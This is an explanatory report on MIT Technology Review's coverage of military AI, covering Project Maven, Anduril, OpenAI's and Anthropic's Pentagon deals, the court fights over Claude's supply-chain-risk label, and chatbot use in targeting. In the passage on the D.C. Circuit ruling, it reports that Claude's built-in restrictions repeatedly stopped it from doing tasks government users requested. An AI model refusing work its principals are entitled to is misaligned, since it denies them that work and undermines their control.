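# MIT Technology Review's coverage of military AI and defense partnerships

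## What does the coverage consist of, and what must a reader know to follow it?

MIT Technology Review, a magazine about technology and its effects, has reported on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2022. It has followed the subject closely since December 2024, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and missiles. The stories cover how AI built for the commercial market reached the US military and what soldiers and analysts do with it there. They center on the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. The reporter James O'Donnell wrote most of them.

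### The magazine and its reporter

MIT Technology Review began in 1899 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which now owns it. In a September 2019 statement, the magazine called itself a not-for-profit company with editorial independence from the university, though senior MIT officers held most of its board seats and MIT's general budget supplied some of its money. MIT also runs Lincoln Laboratory, a research center funded by the Pentagon, which readers may want to consider when reading the magazine's defense stories.

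O'Donnell is a senior reporter for AI at MIT Technology Review, where he covers how the technology is used outside the laboratory, in cars, operating rooms and chatbots. He came from FRONTLINE, the investigative program of American public television. He says he has lately concentrated on AI in policing, war and surveillance, and his military stories overlap with his other reporting, such as his report that a prison phone company trained a model on inmates' calls. He also writes for The Algorithm, the magazine's weekly AI newsletter, which Karen Hao wrote before he joined, when she was the magazine's senior AI reporter.

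### The stories in order

In July 2022, a few months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Heikkilä's *Why business is booming for military AI startups* (2022) described governments putting new money into military AI, including a $1 billion NATO innovation fund. O'Donnell covered the OpenAI partnership in early December 2024 and followed up on December 10 with *We saw a demo of the new AI system powering Anduril's vision* (2024), written from a weapons test site in California.

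Two pieces appeared in April 2025: *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, about a trial by US Marines, and *Phase two of military AI has arrived*, about where such trials might lead. That November, O'Donnell and Helen Warrell of the Financial Times debated the future of war in *The State of AI*, a series the two publications ran together.

Coverage was heaviest in March and April 2026, during the US war with Iran. On March 12, O'Donnell reported in *A defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting* (2026) that chatbots might rank targets. MIT Technology Review published *Where OpenAI's technology could show up in Iran* (2026) four days later. Other stories from these weeks covered a Pentagon plan to let AI companies train models on classified data and AI's role in turning the Iran conflict into "theater". In April the magazine included "The new war room"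 in its list of ten AI topics that matter now, which the trade publication TechTarget shared with its readers.

MIT Technology Review's *Inside Anduril and Meta's quest to make smart glasses for warfare* (2026), published on May 18, describes a prototype headset whose makers imagine soldiers ordering drone strikes by eye movement and voice. In June, MIT Technology Review (2026) collected six of its stories from the previous fourteen months, with updates, in an eBook for subscribers.

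### Reports, columns and opinion

The coverage includes news reports and newsletter columns, and a claim may carry different weight depending on which it appears in. In a news report, such as the March 12 story on targeting, O'Donnell describes what he saw or what sources told him. In a newsletter column, he takes known facts, often from his own reporting, and argues for an interpretation of them. The March 16 piece on OpenAI and Iran, which first appeared in The Algorithm, is a column, as is *Phase two of military AI has arrived*. The June eBook includes both reports and columns, and its list of titles does not show which are which.

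The magazine also publishes opinion pieces by outside writers. In January 2025, for example, it ran *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*, in which Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on China, urged the two governments to cooperate. Such essays are evidence of their writers' views and neither strengthen nor weaken O'Donnell's reporting.

The source for the March 12 report spoke "on background", which means the reporter knows who the person is and may publish what they say, but agrees to identify them only by a general description, in this case "a defense official". Readers therefore cannot judge how much the official could have known, or whether the official had a reason to make a plan sound more settled or more harmless than it was. Reporters accept these terms because so much of the subject is secret. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington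 think tank, introduced Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast episode, by saying that key details of the AI war in Iran remain largely hidden from Americans.

### Two technologies called AI

"AI" in these stories means two different things. The older is computer vision. A computer-vision model is useful only for finding the kinds of objects it was trained to find, such as trucks or missile launchers. Engineers train it on many labeled pictures of those objects. Given a new image, it marks and labels any matches it finds, usually with a score for how close each match is.

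Generative AI produces text or images on request. The most important kind in this coverage is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train it on an enormous and varied body of writing, and it writes an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. One model can therefore summarize a hundred intelligence reports, translate an intercepted message and draft a plan of attack.

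A language model's mistakes are harder to catch than a vision model's. A vision model can miss a truck or label a bus as one, and an analyst can check for this by looking at the image. A language model can include a false statement in a fluent summary, and the only sure way to catch it is to read the original documents, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Much of O'Donnell's coverage concerns the military's move from vision models to language models.

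### Maven, from image to strike

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting forces, starting with drone footage. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the military had more cameras in the air than analysts to watch the recordings, and some of the video was never watched. The program's main product today is the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, gives a detailed public account of the platform. *We saw a demo* describes Maven itself as a program that Palantir operates, but CSIS more exactly describes it as a Pentagon program with many parts, with Palantir as the main contractor for the platform.

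The platform first collects data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including satellites, drones and radar, and placed the results on a single map. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Maven's founding director, said that before such tools people spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analyzing it.

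Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst reviews each one and accepts or rejects it. Once a user selects a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the effect through the same sensors, all on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

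Language models were added to Maven later. According to CSIS, they let an analyst question the platform in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has done this work so far, which is one reason the company's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon matters to Maven.

CSIS reports that the United States used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before it existed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq invasion. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said language models brought a further fivefold gain. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up targeting without any loss of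 rigor, but these figures measure speed and staffing, not the share of targets that people or software misidentified. CSIS also drew part of its account from Palantir's unpublished documentation and public demonstrations.

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it a standing line in the defense budget. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the platform and a companion network.

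### The kill chain and the person in it

The kill chain is the military's term for the sequence from finding a target to assessing the damage. The usual American version has six steps: find, fix (establish the exact location), track, target (choose a weapon and get approval), engage and assess. Officers want to complete these steps faster because they can lose a target if it moves before they strike.

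In November 2024, O'Donnell watched Anduril demonstrate Lattice, its software for linking sensors, drones and weapons and controlling them from one screen. The exercise was to protect a base from a hostile drone. A tower with cameras picked out a distant truck as a possible threat, and Lattice gave the operator the option to send a surveillance drone. The operator clicked, and the drone flew itself to the truck. When the truck went behind some hills and the tower lost sight of it, the drone kept the truck's position on the screen. Someone got out of the truck and launched a drone. Lattice labeled that drone a threat too and gave the operator the option to send an attack drone, which flew out and locked on. One more click would have sent it into the intruding drone, but the exercise stopped there because Anduril is not allowed to bring down drones at that site.

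O'Donnell wrote that one person with a mouse could have managed the entire operation. That person would have needed only a few clicks, each responding to something the software had found and proposed. An Anduril spokesperson told him that Lattice Mesh, the data-sharing part of the system, does not recommend battlefield decisions and only highlights urgent information. That may be true of Lattice Mesh, but in the exercise, the software around it proposed specific actions for the operator to approve.

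With a "human in the loop", a person must check or approve what an AI system proposes before it takes effect. The term implies that a person decides, but it doesn't specify how long they have, what they can see besides the proposal, or how often they refuse one. Critics of military AI have focused on those gaps. In a looser arrangement, a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

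An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The idea is central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the company wanted a promise that Claude would not be used in weapons that "can identify and fire on targets". As O'Donnell saw it, Anduril's attack drone fell outside that definition only because it required one click from a person.

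### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, operator training, and controls that people can readily understand. Senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it.

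The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. A commander who activates a weapon for a given area and period may have exercised enough judgment to satisfy it, even if nobody approves each attack. Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that strike objects to defend a staffed base against sudden attack. Anduril's drone defense would probably qualify for this exemption even if it no longer required the final click. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Software like Maven does not need the review because a person still selects the target. Because the directive is department policy rather than an act of Congress, a secretary of defense can rewrite it.

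In the December 2024 story, Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told O'Donnell that nobody was building an AI system to run an entire decision pipeline, possibly without human intervention, and that explicit US policies would prevent it. If she meant Directive 3000.09, "prevent" is too strong, because the directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

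### The Google protest of 2018

Google was an early technology partner on Maven. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. *Guess who the US military just recruited* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, treats the episode as the standard case study in how technology firms come to work for the military, and quotes the letter: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war."

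The protesters got part of what they wanted. Google let its Maven contract lapse, and in June 2018 it published AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. AI companies learned from the protest that defense contracts could alienate engineers who were hard to replace, and several later labs wrote military limits into their terms of use. The protest did not slow Maven for long. Palantir stepped in soon after Google left, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion.

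## Why did AI companies that had banned military use begin to allow it?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI prohibited military use of its models, but by that December it had agreed to help a weapons maker take down drones. O'Donnell traced the change in *OpenAI's new defense contract completes its military pivot* (December 2024), a news report that ends by arguing that companies that sell to the US military do not get to decide how it uses their products. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested that claim in 2026.

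### How OpenAI's ban came apart

OpenAI's original usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In January 2024 the company deleted the military phrase without announcing it. The new policy had a general rule against using the technology to harm oneself or others, with developing weapons, injuring people and destroying property as examples. Because the policy now banned harmful uses rather than all military use, an army could use ChatGPT for tasks such as translating a repair manual, which the old wording had prohibited. An OpenAI spokesperson told O'Donnell that the company had limited work in mind, such as cybersecurity, suicide prevention and disaster relief.

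Fortune (2024) reported on October 17 that OpenAI was quietly pitching its products to the military and had hired Palantir's former chief information security officer. A week later, OpenAI argued in a national security statement that democracies should lead in AI and that helping them do so served its mission of spreading AI's benefits widely. The White House issued a memorandum the same day ordering the Pentagon and other agencies to use more AI. OpenAI still ruled out uses that "harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons".

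On December 4, OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership in which OpenAI would help build models that pull together urgent data about incoming drones and reduce the workload of the people defending against them. A spokesperson told O'Donnell that the work would cover only the defense of US personnel and facilities against drones and did not involve systems designed to harm others.

### Drones, not people

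OpenAI's defense was that the targets would be drones, not people. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the industry, disagreed. She had written a paper with OpenAI in 2022 on the hazards of its technology. She told O'Donnell that defensive weapons are still weapons, and that a military can often use them offensively, depending on where it places them and what the mission is. For example, an anti-drone system that protects people at a home base could also protect troops advancing into another country.

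Khlaaf has the better argument about the wording of OpenAI's policy. A system that finds and destroys enemy drones is a weapon in the ordinary sense, and a drone is property. OpenAI's answer addresses only one of its three prohibitions, the one on harming people. OpenAI's position is stronger on the ethics, since few people would object to stopping an explosive drone on its way to a barracks. But a company that allows defensive weapons needs a rule for where defense ends, and OpenAI's announcement did not give one. Khlaaf also said that the new policies stressed flexibility and compliance with the law, which in effect accepted whatever military uses the Pentagon saw fit. A little over a year later, the Pentagon demanded almost exactly that in writing.

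In his March 16, 2026 column on OpenAI and Iran, O'Donnell wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anduril had given an update on their partnership since announcing it. Anduril already trained its own models to spot threats in camera and sensor data, so he speculated that OpenAI's models might instead let soldiers ask those systems questions in ordinary language. He did not report that anyone had deployed them this way.

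OpenAI's direct business with the Pentagon is better documented. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a one-year, $200 million contract to prototype AI for uses ranging from military health care to cyber defense. The stated purposes included "warfighting." Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* described it as the company's first formal Pentagon contract.

### Why the companies changed their minds

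O'Donnell considered several motives in a December 2024 report. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year and was looking for new revenue, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already found that Pentagon cloud contracts paid well. Venture capital firms had more than doubled their investment in defense technology in 2021, to $40 billion. Employees also objected less than they had during the 2018 Google protest. Several defense executives told O'Donnell that the clarity of the war in Ukraine had helped them attract money and staff. OpenAI's stated reason was that democracies needed to stay ahead in AI. O'Donnell had no inside account of the decision and presented the financial motive as a possibility.

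Other labs loosened their restrictions at about the same time. In early November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors, as an exception to its own ban on military use. Days later, Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. In February 2025, Google dropped the promise in its AI principles not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate accepted norms. Anthropic differed from the others in loosening its terms for national security customers while keeping specific prohibitions.

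Google and Meta were very profitable and changed course within a few months of OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI's losses are only part of the explanation. All the companies faced a government that wanted to buy, rivalry with China, and staff who were less likely to revolt. Each company that changed course also made it easier for the next one to do so.

### Anthropic refuses "any lawful use"

Anthropic became the Pentagon's main supplier of advanced language models for classified work. According to Fortune (2026), when the dispute began it was the only large commercial AI maker whose models the Pentagon had approved for use, and they were deployed through Palantir. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

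In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and demanded that the company accept the term by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26.

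Both sides said they did not want the prohibited uses. The Pentagon denied any intention of using AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), but it wanted the law, not a supplier, to set the limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. In a CBS News interview quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), he argued that beyond those rules, people had to put some trust in the military. Michael was wrong about weapons, because Directive 3000.09 does not ban fully autonomous ones. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that using them could endanger troops and civilians.

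On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered military contractors and their partners to stop all business with it, as Bloomberg Law's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. He allowed six months to switch to another provider. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation the next week, a step that Toropin (2026) called unprecedented.

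### O'Donnell's case against the OpenAI agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27 and published an account of it the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's red lines, and OpenAI presented the deal as proof that a company could keep them and still sell to the military. O'Donnell argued in the newsletter column *OpenAI's "compromise" with the Pentagon is what Anthropic feared* (March 2026) that OpenAI had accepted much of what Anthropic refused.

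He began with the contract excerpt OpenAI had published. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then lists laws and policies that the Pentagon must follow anyway. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contract law at George Washington University, pointed out that the excerpt did not give OpenAI what Anthropic had wanted, a right of its own to forbid otherwise lawful uses.

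The argument also depends on how much the law permits. O'Donnell recalled the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, which government agencies had judged legal and courts ruled unlawful only after long fights. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and that using AI to analyze enough of it could amount to mass surveillance. If the contract restates the law and the law permits this much, the Pentagon has kept the right to "any lawful use".

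OpenAI's second safeguard was the set of safety controls that it builds into its models and runs alongside them. O'Donnell replied that the company had not explained how its rules for the military would differ from those for ordinary users. OpenAI also planned to run these controls in a classified setting for the first time within months.

Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied to this kind of criticism by arguing that anyone who expects the government to break the law should not expect it to honor a company's red lines either. O'Donnell responded that limits can be worth having even when enforcement is imperfect, because contract terms affect how officials behave, what overseers can check and how much political damage a violation does. He could have added that Mulligan's argument is about a government that breaks the law, while Jain's example involves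 no lawbreaking. In that case, a written prohibition would add a limit that the law does not provide.

### Checking the argument against OpenAI's terms

On March 2, OpenAI added such a prohibition. The new language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. It also covers tracking or monitoring them with commercially acquired personal data, the practice Jain described as legal. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

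O'Donnell's first premise no longer holds for surveillance, because this part of the contract goes beyond existing law. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some uncertainty about what it prohibits. An analyst who searches a large purchased dataset for foreign targets could learn a great deal about Americans without intending to, and the published text does not make clear whether that would break the agreement.

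His argument is stronger on weapons, where OpenAI published no new language. The company's stated red line rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract provides only that the system will not "independently direct" such weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so this clause forbids much less than the red line suggests.

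OpenAI says that the contract locks in the surveillance and weapons rules in force when it was signed, so later policy changes would not loosen the limits. The published excerpt only partly supports this. It includes the 2023 date of Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing weapons, but gives no date for the policies on when a human must be in control. The full contract may contain a clearer clause.

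OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models. It will run them only in the cloud, keep control of the safety software and involve its own cleared staff. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. This rules out running an OpenAI model aboard a drone that has lost its connection. A connected drone could still take instructions from a model in the cloud, so the restriction on weapons also depends on the safety software and the staff who oversee it. O'Donnell's objection that nobody had tested these controls in classified work was fair when he made it. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

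### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One case went to Judge Rita Lin in the Northern District of California. The other fell under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear it.

Lin ruled first, temporarily blocking the designation and Trump's order to federal agencies on March 26. O'Donnell discussed Lin's 43-page order in another newsletter column, *The Pentagon's culture war tactic against Anthropic has backfired* (March 2026), and argued that officials had turned an ordinary contract dispute into a public fight by posting first and working out the legal grounds later. The government had used Claude for much of 2025 without complaint. It justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic could build in a "kill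 switch", but Lin found that the government's lawyers had no evidence for this. The lawyers also conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had no legal effect.

O'Donnell's headline proved right about only one of the two cases. On August 27, Lin made her decision final, ruling for Anthropic on every claim but one and finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained, but the government could not punish Anthropic more widely for refusing its terms and criticizing it in public.

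A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, upholding the exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported two facts that the court relied on: restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The judges also rejected the claim of retaliation. In their view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

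The judges disagreed mainly over whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The law covers sabotage, malicious functions and other ways to "manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar actors in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something with skill, and held that Anthropic's conduct matters regardless of its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that this reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

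O'Donnell's 2024 claim that suppliers do not decide how the military uses their products proved too strong. Throughout 2025, Anthropic decided some uses through its terms and Claude's refusals. OpenAI later won a limit on surveillance that the law did not require. But the D.C. Circuit has allowed the Pentagon to treat a supplier that insists on its own limits as a security risk. A company can still refuse to sell, but it also risks losing business with other military contractors.

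The full D.C. Circuit may overturn the ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The panel had found the notice adequate. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would take the case, because it had overturned rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Lin's decision was still in effect on the day of the D.C. Circuit ruling, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), but it does not lift the exclusion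 under the 2018 law.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

On March 6, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which put the deadline in early September. The work was still unfinished on September 10, when Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all of the Maven work had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

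By mid-October the Pentagon had confirmed that it no longer used Anthropic's products. According to a summary in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), several sources told the BBC that Claude had remained in use until early October, including in operations against Iran. This may not contradict Michael, since the military could have been using Claude outside Maven. A former defense official told the BBC that removing an integrated model was painful because such systems are not "plug and play".

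Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on October 11 that the switch had not affected operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported that the Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with some whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Palantir has a commercial interest in this account, because it sells customers the ability to switch between models. Michael said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. With several suppliers, it has less to lose if another one refuses its terms.

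## How is the Pentagon using generative AI, and how good is the evidence?

The evidence is weaker for higher-stakes uses. The Pentagon publishes user numbers for its office chatbots, and two Marine officers spoke under their own names about using a language model for intelligence work. The public account of targeting comes mostly from anonymous sources.

### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, gives its staff commercial chatbots for unclassified work. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), reported over 1.2 million users in May in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reported 1.5 million by June, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more than 2 million in one week in September.

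Most of this work is mundane. Scott Bade of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, said in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* that the military mainly uses AI to predict maintenance needs, handle logistics and move supplies. Stanley wrote that the platform had deployed over 60,000 agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Some search federal law to help staff meet legislative requirements. But others give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a wrong answer could be serious.

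The number of users doesn't measure how good the answers are. Stanley said the agents improve effectiveness and reduce costs, but he gave no error rates or savings figures in his statement. He also said the Pentagon had trained more than 30,000 people to use the platform, which is about 2.5 percent of the users he counted.

O'Donnell's March 16 column included office work among the places where OpenAI's technology might be used in the Iran war. OpenAI had announced on February 9, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that ChatGPT would join the platform, which it described as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". That is roughly the Pentagon's entire workforce, and Stanley's count three months later was less than half of it. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT did not arrive until August 31, along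 with xAI's Grok. In *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, Tucker (2026) attributed the wait to months of security testing. The opening 38-day air campaign against Iran had ended in early April, so ChatGPT on GenAI.mil played no part in it.

### The Marines' intelligence trial

*Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (O'Donnell, 2025) describes the best-documented use in the coverage, a trial by the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit. About 2,500 of the unit's service members sailed around the Pacific for much of 2024, and their intelligence staff tested tools from Vannevar Labs, a company founded by veterans of US intelligence.

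Vannevar collects open-source intelligence (unclassified material such as news articles, social media posts and videos) in dozens of languages. Its models translate the material, flag possible threats and estimate political sentiment. Analysts then ask questions about it in a chat window much like ChatGPT's. Captain Kristin Enzenauer used the system to translate and summarize foreign news, and Captain Will Lowdon used it to help write daily and weekly reports for his commanders.

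Lowdon said that the Marines still had to validate the sources, and neither officer considered errors a significant problem. They had used the tool for months and spoke on the record, which makes their accounts stronger evidence than most of what follows. But users can count only the errors they notice, and both officers worked for commanders who encouraged them to use the tool.

The magazine could not evaluate Vannevar's sentiment models, which classify texts as friendly or hostile toward, for example, American forces. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told O'Donnell that sentiment is so subjective that even people would struggle to assess it from media reports alone.

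Chris Mouton, a senior engineer at the research organization RAND, had tested models on a similar task. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and an older GPT model tuned for intelligence work to flag foreign propaganda, then compared their answers with those of human experts. The models struggled with subtler propaganda, though Mouton thought they could still help with other analysis. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so his result is weak evidence of how well current models would do. But his test shows that outsiders can measure this sort of performance if they have access to the model and a set of expert answers.

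The Pentagon expanded its use of Vannevar's tools without publishing such a test. In November 2024 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from startups, gave the company a production contract worth up to $99 million to supply the tools to more military units. GZERO Media reported that by March 2026 some military officials, whom it did not name, were claiming to have produced intelligence reports that "no human hands" had touched. If they were right, no one had checked those reports in the way Lowdon described.

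Faster analysis also makes it harder to decide what to classify. In *Phase two of military AI has arrived*, O'Donnell discussed classification by compilation, the principle that a collection of unclassified facts can itself be classified. Suppose one public document gives a radar's range, another its location and a third its maintenance schedule. An enemy with all three might work out when and where to attack. An analyst once needed time and luck to find them, but a language model can combine hundreds of documents in a single answer. Mouton told O'Donnell that nobody had a great answer to how the military should classify the results. Officials risk exposing secrets if they classify too little and keeping useful reports from people who need them if they classify too much.

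### A chatbot that ranks targets

In the March 12, 2026 report, an unnamed defense official described how a chatbot might help choose targets. Personnel would give a list of possible targets to a generative AI system on a classified network and ask it to analyze the list and rank the targets by priority, taking into account factors such as where aircraft currently are. People would then check the results.

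This would add a conversational layer to Maven, whose software already ranks weapons for a chosen target. An officer could also ask a language model which targets to hit first and set the criteria in an ordinary sentence, for example by prioritizing missile launchers that threaten a particular ship. The officer could then change the criteria and ask again.

The official gave this as an example of how such a system might work and would not confirm or deny that the military was using one. O'Donnell therefore had good evidence that at least one official found the practice acceptable enough to describe, but none of how often a chatbot had ranked targets, which model had done it or how well.

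### Training on classified data

O'Donnell followed this on March 17 with *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* (2026), again relying on a defense official who spoke on background. Claude could already answer questions about classified documents, but reading a document to answer a question doesn't change the model's internal settings. Training changes them, so what the model learns from the documents can affect its answers to anyone who uses it later.

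Under the plan, a company would place a copy of its model in a data center accredited for classified work and train it there on the Pentagon's data. The Pentagon would still own the data, though company employees with security clearances might see some of it in rare cases. Officials first wanted to test how well models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

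Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI center at CSIS and formerly worked on policy at OpenAI and Google, was most worried about leaks within the military. A model might learn an operative's name from a human intelligence report and reveal it to someone in another department who wasn't authorized to know it. Administrators can restrict access to the report, but a trained model doesn't store the name in a separate file that they can restrict. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group with the same access, but it would lose some of the benefit of sharing. Mehta was less worried about leaks to the public or back to the AI company, which he thought a well-designed system could largely prevent.

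This anonymous disclosure was confirmed two months later, when Stanley told Congress under his own name that the Pentagon would build national computing centers of at least 100 megawatts to train very large models on "national scale classified datasets". Smaller regional centers would adapt models to local needs, such as recognizing particular military equipment or understanding dialects in intercepted communications. This plan was more ambitious than the one O'Donnell reported, which involved adapting copies of commercial models. Stanley's statement did not address Mehta's problem.

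### Did a chatbot rank targets in combat?

The two March reports differ on whether the military was using chatbots to rank targets. On March 12, the official would not confirm it. On March 17, O'Donnell stated as fact that the military had done so in combat. The first report does not support that claim, but other reporting gives it some support.

The Washington Post had already covered the practice in early March. Three people familiar with Maven said that the system was helping with "real-time targeting and target prioritisation" and that Claude was embedded in it, according to The News' summary of the Post's story, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). A second Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), reported that during planning Maven had suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them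 by importance. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) quoted The Wall Street Journal's list of Central Command's uses of Claude, which included "target identification".

None of this shows which part of the system did the ranking. Maven contains many models, and most of its targeting functions predate Claude's role in it. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, likewise described Claude as an interface that helps the other components work together and does not recommend targets.

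Other writers described a larger role for Claude. GZERO Media said it recommended what to hit and with which weapon. Klare (2026) wrote in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to generate target lists and rank them by strategic importance. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command had used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets. They linked that statement to the Post's early March story, so it is not independent confirmation.

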